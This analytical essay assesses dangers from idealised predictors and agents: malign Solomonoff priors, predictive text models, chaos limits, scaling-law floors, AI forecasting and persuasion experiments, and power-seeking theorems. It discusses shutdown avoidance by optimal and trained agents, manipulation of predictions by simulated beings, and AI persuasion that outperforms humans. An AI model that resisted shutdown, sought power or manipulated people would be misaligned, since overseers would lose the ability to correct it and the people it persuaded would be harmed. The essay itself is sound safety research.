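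Designers can remove much of this danger without making the predictor less skilful. They can have it give no forecast on some randomly chosen days, and ask it only what would happen on a day without a forecast. The answer for the original bank would be about 2%. Depositors may still react to that number, but the number no longer has to match their reaction. The method will work less well if people come to depend on forecasts, because a day without one would then be unusual and might frighten depositors.

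### Simulated agents and Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence. It takes every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over the programs q whose output begins with x.

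Suppose only two programs fit the data, a 10-bit program that prints 0 next and a 13-bit program that prints 1. The first has 8 times the weight of the second, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. No computer can carry out the full calculation, because some programs run forever and no algorithm can identify all of them. In theory, though, the method learns very well. For any sequence that some program generates, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program.

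Solomonoff induction has unlimited computing power but only limited evidence, so unlike a perfect predictor, it can be wrong. The argument that it is dangerous is about who might exploit its mistakes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that intelligent beings simulated by programs within Solomonoff induction could manipulate its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length. Some very short programs simulate entire universes, since simple laws can produce rich behaviour. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve, spread and work out the laws they live under. They realise that someone elsewhere might be using Solomonoff induction to make decisions, and that it includes the program running their universe. If they care about what happens elsewhere, they have a reason to make their universe's output match what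 that person has observed so far, so that their program keeps its weight. When an important decision comes, they can change the output to get the decision they want, provided programs like theirs carry enough of the total weight to control the forecast.

The premise about weight sounds the least plausible. Xu makes it more intuitive with an imaginary programming language in which every character outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put an ordinary program inside quotation marks and add a single command that runs it. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what someone will type next might simulate a simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating that person.

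An honest program also has to specify which of the countless places in our universe the data comes from. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to specify a universe with intelligent beings. He bases this on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, which he thinks needs about 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 to specify which cell to read. Picking out an important decision that someone is making with Solomonoff induction takes at least a million bytes, so specifying the other universe would add little to the total. The beings can also ignore every universe where nobody uses the method for anything important. Xu thinks this could raise their relative weight by a factor of a billion or more, equivalent to making their program 30 bits shorter.

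Xu argues that a program which predicts well and then deceives need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because the deception comes from the beings' own reasoning and needs no extra code. Groups of beings with opposed aims would not necessarily cancel each other out. Weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe could dominate the rest. Even a hundred equally matched groups could avoid cancelling out if each decided to act with a probability of 1%.

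*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* raises a harder problem, which is that the beings can't learn from anything they observe which events in their universe the program prints. Christiano replied in the comments that they can send many signals at once, such as by arranging matter in star-sized patterns or staging collisions at unprecedented energies. Only a tiny fraction of possible printing rules would pick up any of these signals, but he thinks a far smaller fraction would single out one particular camera on Earth, which is what the honest program needs. The critic answered that beings who know nothing about the printing rule can only guess. Christiano's argument depends on the ratio of these two fractions, which nobody has calculated.

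The idealisation matters most when we consider how much computation the beings need. To influence a decision, they must first simulate or otherwise understand the person making it. Xu accepts that this might take more computation than it is worth to them, though he expects some universes to have computing power to spare. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a blog post by nostalgebraist (2024), raises a more basic problem. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, so beings inside a computer program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but a sensible substitute would favour programs that give answers quickly. A program that has to simulate a universe until life evolves before it makes a useful prediction is extremely slow. The beings can therefore influence only the ideal method, whose users they can't simulate.

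The effect depends on how strongly the substitute favours speed. The "speed prior", which Xu considers as a remedy, adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the running time. A program that takes 10^120 steps then loses only as much weight as it would if it were 400 bits longer, which may not be decisive when descriptions run to a million bytes. A fixed limit is much harsher, because slower programs have no influence on a system that abandons every program after 10^18 steps.

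In reply to nostalgebraist, a commenter pointed out that people often influence processes they could never reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can work out how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The commenter also defended studying an ideal and then correcting for the differences. In response, nostalgebraist said this is safe only when small departures from the ideal have small effects, and suspected that Solomonoff induction is an exception, a singular limit of the kind Batterman discusses in physics. An approximate predictor contains beings who reason about a cruder predictor, which contains beings who reason about an even cruder one, and the errors might grow at each level. The commenter thought this unlikely, because chess programs play well even when they model the opponent's distant replies very crudely, but was unsure.

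In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes moving some way towards Christiano's view. He accepts that Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the fact that any predictor is a machine inside the world. A hypothesis in which outsiders simulate important decision-makers explains this simply, because such outsiders would have no interest in simulating the inside of a star. But he also lists what these outsiders would need, including simple laws of physics, life that evolves early, a great deal of computing power and a strong concern for other universes. Their hypothesis would also lose weight over time. If it implied an even chance of interference at each important moment, 20 such moments without interference would cut its weight by a factor of about a million. He guesses that Solomonoff induction probably isn't malign in practice.

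A review posted under Xu's essay argues that the problem could extend well beyond this one ideal to any AI that favours simple explanations, forms its hypotheses directly about its own observations, and can work out what sorts of universe would produce simulations of it. The review warns against relying on AI systems being too weak for this. If the review is right, the danger begins at some finite level of ability, but it does not estimate that level and leaves the formal analysis for later.

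A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests a computable version of the method, which helps to show what might carry over to real systems. It includes only programs below some length that finish within some number of steps. Its total error exceeds that of any fast K-bit predictor by at most K bits. That rules out frequent mistakes, but as another commenter replied, it doesn't rule out a single well-timed one. If K is 1,000, a forecast that gives the truth a probability of one in a million uses up only about 20 of those bits. With a tight time limit, the program behind that forecast could not be a simulated universe, but it might be a compact learning program with its own goals. According to Xu, Christiano has made roughly the same argument about neural networks. This worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it has to come from studying what training produces, not from the argument about simulated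 universes.

### Predicting text and writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that although language models learn from text that people wrote, the task of predicting that text does not limit their ability to that of the writers. GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of language models, and the essay dates from the time of GPT-4.

His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes. Someone can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A reader who has seen only "8633" has to factor it to know what comes next. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still write the line in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to predict the rest of it from the product. The same is true of a text preceded by its hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the text but hard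 to reverse. The results section of a scientific paper can also be hard to predict, even though the researchers only had to run the experiment and report what happened. Human errors fit the pattern too, since an actress who plays you convincingly has to guess which mistakes you will make but doesn't become as error-prone as you are.

The argument is that training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the actual next word, and that some next words are harder to predict than to write. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore have abilities that no human writer has. Some of these abilities would be dangerous if misused. For example, many websites store passwords as hashes, so a system that could reverse any hash could break into many accounts.

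The case for most of these abilities depends on the predictor being perfect, and it is easy to calculate how little a model loses by falling short. A random 300-digit prime contains roughly 1,000 bits of information, and once a reader knows one prime factor of a product, the other follows by division. If one line listing such a product and its two prime factors appears for every billion words of training text, the ability to factor the products would improve a model's average score by about a millionth of a bit per word. A model could therefore be extremely close to the best possible average and still be unable to factor large numbers. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't manage it for sizeable primes. What a model actually learns depends on its architecture, its computing budget and how often the relevant text appears, none of which is fixed by the definition of the task.

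Several reviewers of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* complained that it switches between the training task and the trained system. One described the title as a strong claim about what GPTs are and the body as an argument for a weaker claim, that developers train them on a prediction task. A reply under another copy of the essay says that people use "GPT" for two things, one of which is better described as a "simulator", the writer janus's term for a model that can generate many kinds of text by sampling from its own predictions. The essay also says it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, since their task is so different from being human. That claim is about the trained system, so it would need evidence from inside trained systems.

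Others objected to the statement that GPT's task is harder than being a human. They argued that being human has no ceiling either, because a cleverer person does better at most of what people try to do. A fair comparison would have to set a standard of performance for each task. Predicting the signals from your own eyes well enough to get through the day is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but mainly because the second standard is so much higher. In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, on which the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. The commenter who proposed this reading added that the same is true of nearly every task, including chess and calculating digits of π.

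On this reading the argument is sound, and it refutes one objection to the reach premise, that language models can't surpass people because people wrote the training data. The argument does not show that any model will surpass people, or how much training that would take. A reviewer in 2024 added that the question was already losing practical importance, because developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback, and a limit on pure text prediction would not apply to those models.

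### How far each danger carries over

The danger threshold for the bank is low, because a simple model can cross it if enough depositors believe its forecasts. The claim about simulated universes is at the other extreme. Nobody has identified a level of ability at which a computable predictor could be steered this way, and limits on running time seem to rule out the cases Christiano describes. Reversing hashes and factoring large numbers fall in between. A large enough finite computer could do both, so each ability has a finite threshold, but the argument from text prediction doesn't establish where that threshold is or whether training would ever reach it.

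These dangers also need different remedies. The owners of a forecasting system can prevent the bank run by withholding its forecasts, but a system that can reverse hashes is just as dangerous when its owners keep its answers private. A limit on running time protects against simulated universes but not against the bank run, because the forecast that causes the run takes only a moment to compute.

The danger from influential forecasts can also arise in language models. If developers keep training a model on web pages that people wrote after reading its earlier output, its predictions affect its own training data. Perdomo and colleagues' analysis of retraining is then relevant to the model, however capable it is.

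## How far real systems fall short of the ideal

Real predictors do worse than a perfect one because they have only part of the evidence, small errors in that evidence can grow, and some useful calculations would take too long. Randomness in the world limits a perfect predictor too, so it lowers the best achievable accuracy without widening the gap between real and perfect predictors.

It can be hard to tell randomness from missing information. Someone who calls a fair coin toss will be right half the time. A robot with a high-speed camera could measure the coin's spin and do much better, so most of what looked like randomness was information the person didn't have.

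### Data and computing power

*Don't Fear the Reaper*, the critique of Bostrom's self-improvement scenario, treats prediction as Bayesian updating. If H is a hypothesis and D is the data, the predictor calculates

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D).

A predictor that updates a prior P(H) on data can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from a better prior, or obtaining better data. Its calculation can't be more accurate than a perfect one, and its hardware limits its speed. The prior is what the predictor believes before it has any evidence, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one. There is no such limit on data, but the predictor can't get more of it just by thinking.

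Suppose engineers test 20 pumps of a new design and 2 of them fail. The failure rate is probably 10%, give or take 7 percentage points. A computer a million times faster than theirs would give the same estimate and the same margin of error. To halve the margin, the engineers have to test about four times as many pumps.

Sometimes the data are complete but the calculation would take too long, as with searching every legal continuation in chess. For predicting people, nobody knows how long the calculation would take. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. The estimates range from about 10^12 operations per second, if a fairly simple model of each neuron is enough, to 10^43, if the simulation has to follow the random motion of molecules. Predicting people by simulating them might therefore be feasible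 or infeasible, depending on how much detail the simulation needs.

### Chaos and pinball

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts argues that in pinball, for example, neither a person nor an AI can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers.

A simplified table shows why. Three fixed discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand at least L = 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless surface. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance δ when it reaches a disc. Because the disc is curved, the ball meets the surface at an angle that is off by at least δ/R, and the bounce doubles this error. By the time the ball has crossed to the next disc, its path is off by at least 2Lδ/R, which is 5δ. After n bounces,

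error ≥ 5ⁿδ.

If the initial error is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, the error after 12 bounces is 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball heading for the middle of a disc might miss it. Better instruments wouldn't help much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. So 12 bounces is roughly as far ahead as any intelligence could predict.

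Predicting each further bounce requires five times the precision. Someone who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about 3 bounces, and someone who can aim to within a thousandth of a millimetre can predict about 6. The weather behaves similarly. According to AI Impacts, simulations of the weather more than about 10 days ahead do worse than the historical averages for the same place. Those averages are still informative, and a more capable system might find statistical patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed.

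Critics on LessWrong accepted the geometry but rejected the conclusion about skill. Expert players trap the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to them, so they never need to predict 12 bounces. One critic said that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. A machine could also limit the error by reacting quickly. If it corrected the ball's path after every bounce, with an aiming error of a tenth of a millimetre, the error would stay at about half a millimetre. The critics pointed out that engineers control the chaotic plasma in fusion reactors this way, with systems that are not very clever but react extremely quickly.

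AI Impacts is right about plans that depend on a single action with no later corrections. Its example is an AI that says something to its operator, which slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in their next conversation and starts a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly machines. Chaos rules out planning such a chain in advance, however intelligent the AI is. But the critics are right about any task in which a system can keep observing and correcting, so chaos doesn't rule out an AI that sends a new message every day and adapts to the replies.

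### The floor under a language model's loss

For language models, researchers have tried to measure the distance to the ideal. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

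L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The N term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the D term is the extra loss from its limited training. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because a writer could nearly always have continued the text in more than one way.

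*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula attributes 0.082 of Chinchilla's loss to its size and 0.075 to its training, which puts it 0.157 above the floor, E.

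Halving the size term requires 2^(1/0.3478), or about 7.3, times as many parameters (N). Halving the training term requires 2^(1/0.3658), or about 6.7, times as many tokens (D). Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving the gap requires about 49 times as much computation, and halving it again multiplies the computation by another 49.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss above floor | Typical probability given to the actual next token |
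|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.157 | 13.9% |
| Gap halved | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 49 | 0.078 | 15.0% |
| Gap halved twice | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 2,400 | 0.039 | 15.6% |
| Ideal predictor | – | – | – | 0 | 16.2% |

The typical probability is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities used to calculate the loss L. Even the ideal predictor usually cannot predict the next token with certainty.

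These figures depend heavily on the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them, and one of Chinchilla's creators confirmed this. With the original constants, halving the gap would take about 88 times the computation, and the floor would be 1.69 instead of 1.82. The correction involved no new training, but it raised the estimated floor by 0.12, about four fifths of Chinchilla's estimated distance from it.

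The constants also describe models from 2022 or earlier, and recent work suggests caution in extrapolating from them. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the same formula to four published sets of training runs, including data from Besiroglu and colleagues. For each set, they looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, then compared predictions at up to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. Predictions of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in one set and up to 146 in others. This was partly because the standard method doesn't reliably find the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum still gave predictions that differed by a factor of about 75.

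A different formula may also predict better. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival on one collection of training runs. The rival's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of Chinchilla's when both were fitted to only an L-shaped subset of the runs, but the errors were nearly equal when both were fitted to the full collection.

Even E may depend on the type of model as well as the text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a higher floor for diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once, than for the usual models, which generate one token after another. The unpredictability of the text doesn't depend on the model, so the difference probably comes from the type of model, and a better type might go below a fitted E.

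Loss is also a poor measure of danger. Gopher, Chinchilla's predecessor, used about the same amount of computation but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. By the corrected formula, Gopher's loss was just 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla improved on Gopher's score by more than 7% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions. So a small drop in loss towards the floor can bring a noticeable gain in ability. Nobody can tell from the loss which ability will improve, because a model can lower its average loss equally by getting better at predicting football reports or chemistry texts.

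### The falling apple

Language models learn from trillions of words, while the ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's essay "That Alien Message" (2008) has almost no data. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. He argues more broadly that people learn far less from their evidence than they could.

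The pseudonymous blogger titotal replied in 2023 that many different theories fit the frames equally well. Three frames give three heights, which a model with constant acceleration can fit exactly by adjusting the apple's starting height, starting speed and acceleration. Testing whether the acceleration is constant would therefore require a fourth frame. Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's would be much harder. For an apple falling one metre, the two theories' predictions differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, while one pixel of the video might cover a millimetre.

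Yudkowsky's claim could still be true as he worded it, because thinking of a theory is easy for an ideal reasoner. Solomonoff induction, for example, gives some weight to every computable hypothesis before it sees any frames. But to make good predictions or build a working device, a reasoner needs to give the right theory much more weight than its rivals, and titotal is right that three frames of an apple can't justify doing that for general relativity.

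The dispute matters less for real language models, since they are trained on physics textbooks. They mainly lack data that people lack too, such as how patients will respond to a new drug. To get that data, an AI has to run experiments or wait for someone else to run them.

### The margin over people

The main objection to all of these arguments is that they compare real systems with the ideal, when the relevant comparison is with their opponents. To get past a bank's security, an AI only needs to be better than the bank's security team. Similarly, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without playing perfect chess.

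Limits on the ideal matter if they leave little "headroom", AI Impacts' term for the room above human ability. Chess has plenty of headroom, but noughts and crosses has none because many children already play it perfectly. Predicting a long series of pinball bounces has very little, because nothing can do it well.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that headroom is small for long-term goals. They think detailed prediction helps with short-term tasks, while long-term success depends on rules of thumb that a cleverer system can't improve much. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that the data could mean that leaders need other qualities, such as charisma, some of which go with lower test scores. It agrees that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence,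 but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments and tournaments have since produced evidence on both abilities.

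### Forecasting

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error over many questions. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, professional forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus improve on that baseline by 0.13, to about 0.12. In sports, prediction markets improve on that baseline by only 0.04.

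How much the professionals could still improve depends on how much of the remaining 0.12 is avoidable. If the best possible forecast for every question were either 90% or 10%, a perfect predictor would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the professionals could improve by only 0.03. If the best possible forecasts were 98% or 2%, a perfect predictor would score about 0.02, and most of the professionals' error would be avoidable. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

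When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 on a leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute, while GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 (lower is better). In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters still led and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also reported superforecasters ahead in every category of the institute's benchmark that spring, although few questions had been settled and most of those were short-term. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

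In July the institute found that AI systems had probably already caught up with superforecasters. On 5 September 2026 an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal Cups for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. One man in Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

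The Cup is weaker evidence than it sounds. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, though he now thinks AI is close to human performance.

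AI may also still be behind in some kinds of forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI equals or beats top people on standard questions, but says that about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these. Forecasts over several years are also largely untested.

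*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting and persuasion predictions as already falsified or about to be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified, because parity is not a meaningful lead and the Cup didn't test AI against teams of trained people with good tools. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. Because those people wouldn't be using AI, that forecast could come true without Narayanan and Kapoor being wrong.

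Still, the idea that skilled people are already close to the limit looks less plausible than it did in 2025. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The same fivefold increase on the pinball table, from 2 bounces to 10, would take about 400,000 times the precision. If skill can extend human forecasts that far, world affairs probably aren't as chaotic as pinball on this timescale, and forecasts may still have room to improve.

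AI forecasts are much cheaper and faster than human ones, even if they are no more accurate. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Someone planning a fraud could use AI to get forecasts for a thousand possible targets, which no team of superforecasters could provide in time.

### Persuasion

AI Impacts suggested in 2023 that the ceiling on persuasion might be fairly low. Parts of the brain behave chaotically, often over less than a second, so an AI probably couldn't simulate someone and test messages on the simulation until one worked. That may be true, but recent experiments suggest that AI doesn't need such a simulation to be more persuasive than skilled people.

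*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best human persuaders, except the randomly recruited ones, who could earn a £10 bonus.

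| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the policy positions and done about eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The debaters' deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table shows 4.6 because it uses the AI's average across experiments.) None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

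The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did. Much of the AI's advantage came from speed, as it does for a machine controlling a pinball, and the AI needed no detailed model of anyone's brain.

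In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. The participants had agreed to take part in a study and talked with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do with an unsolicited political message. The results might be different face to face, or against experienced negotiators or salespeople.

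These experiments are good evidence that it is possible to be more persuasive than trained people are, at least by text. They don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing your mind about a policy doesn't usually harm you, and giving a few pence to charity is a very small sacrifice. A closer test would measure whether AI is better than professional fraudsters at getting people to hand over their savings, but it would be hard to run ethically.

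Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. That is reasonable for forecasting, where many professionals already use AI for research, but less reassuring for persuasion, because the person being persuaded often has no such help. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

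## Theorems about optimal agents and what they show about trained ones

For systems that act rather than forecast, the ideal is the optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that earns the highest expected reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that under most ways of assigning rewards, optimal policies keep options open and avoid shutdown. Researchers have since extended the result to less capable agents, while critics have questioned whether we can learn much from it about the agents people train.

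### Counting rewards

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which fixes the probabilities of the next state. Each state also has a reward. A robot vacuum cleaner might have one state for each position in a flat and another for being switched off. Someone who knows the layout but not the rewards can't work out the optimal policy, but they can still ask how many ways of assigning rewards would make a particular action optimal.

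Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, A, B, C or shutdown, and can't leave shutdown. It cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the reward of the state it settles in matters. Let the four rewards be 10, 5, 2 and 1. Of the 24 ways to assign these rewards to the states, 6 give shutdown the 10, so shutdown is best in a quarter of the cases and the optimal policy avoids it in the rest. The probability that shutdown is best is also one in four if the rewards are independent random draws from one continuous distribution. With n alternatives to shutdown, it is 1/(n + 1).

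The theorem generalises this count. Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of a reward assignment its "orbit", and they define the orbit of a probability distribution over rewards in the same way. For a distribution D, let P_D(shutdown) be the probability that settling in shutdown is optimal, and P_D(elsewhere) the probability that settling somewhere else is. If the agent can reach at least one other state where it can stay, then for every D,

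#{D′ in the orbit of D: P_D′(elsewhere) > P_D′(shutdown)} ≥ #{D′ in the orbit of D: P_D′(elsewhere) < P_D′(shutdown)}.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the rearrangements, in which shutdown can tie but never win. The three-to-one margin in the example is larger than the theorem guarantees, because it depends on one reward being higher than all the others. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, shutdown is one of the best states in three of the four rearrangements, but never the only one.

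A companion result covers options in general. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second, provided the agent can't reach the same states some other way. In Pac-Man, for example, a player with a ghost immediately to the left can move left and die, or move away and keep thousands of possible futures. An optimal player moves away under most possible reward assignments, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

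Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its average ability to get what it might want:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an agent in shutdown has a power of 1/2, because it can only receive that state's reward. A patient agent that can choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among three has 3/4.

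An optimal agent doesn't always take the route with more power. Suppose a long route keeps three final states within reach, while a short one leads directly to two of them. The long route gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but an optimal agent will take it only if the extra state is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only to optimal agents, which know their environment perfectly. Turner and colleagues use a lottery to show how much this matters. Under some policy you choose the winning ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win.

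Their formal version gives an agent an astronomical number of actions. Half lead left, where it can easily reach either of two final states. The other half lead right, where there are three final states. Two of these can each be reached by only one action, and every other action leads to the third. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, an optimal agent goes right in three cases out of five. A learner that explores by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two states that are hard to reach. It will have found two final states on the left and one on the right, so it goes left in two cases out of three. With enough exploration the learner would eventually behave like the optimal agent, but that would take far too long to matter, as in Palacios's examples from physics.

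The shutdown result also assumes a very patient agent. An agent that cares only about its next reward gains nothing from having more options later.

The most important assumption is that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Designers of a vacuum cleaner try to reward clean floors and are very unlikely to give the highest reward to an arbitrary spot under the sofa. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that avoiding bad incentives may still be hard. They say their results do not "mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. They conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and say they don't yet understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

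### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirements that the agent be optimal and see its whole environment. It requires only that the agent's choices be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its goal can change what it does. Suppose that whenever a goal leads the agent to choose shutdown, n different rearrangements of that goal lead it to choose something else. If no two of the resulting goals are the same, each orbit contains at least n times as many goals that favour avoiding shutdown as goals that favour shutdown. In the example with states A, B and C, n is 3, which gives the same three-to-one margin as before.

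This is easy to check with a very limited agent. Suppose it looks at only two of the four states, chosen at random, and settles in the better one. Shutdown is one of the two half the time, and is the better of the pair in half of those cases, so the agent again settles there in one case in four. An agent that picks the worst state it can find also shuts down in one case in four, as does one that picks at random.

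This is good evidence that the tendency doesn't depend on perfect optimisation. It also shows that the tendency requires little ability, which limits what we can infer from it about danger. If shutdown is one of four equally available states, an agent that picks at random avoids it three times in four, but that agent poses no threat to someone who comes to unplug it. The theorem covers which state an agent would choose, while the danger depends on whether the agent could reach that state despite people trying to stop it.

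The theorem does not apply, for example, to a program that always stops when someone presses a button, whatever its goal, because rearranging the goal will not change the program's choice.

### Trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the result to training. They suppose an agent learns a goal, which they model as a reward assignment that may differ from the one its developers used. A goal is "training-compatible" if everything the agent did in training would be optimal under that goal. They assume the agent learns one of these goals at random. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it visited in training.

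Since the agent never visited the new states in training, their rewards didn't affect its behaviour there. If you swap two of those rewards, the goal is still training-compatible. So for any compatible goal that makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state gives another compatible goal that favours avoiding shutdown. If n states are available for the swap, at least n compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown for each one that favours shutting down.

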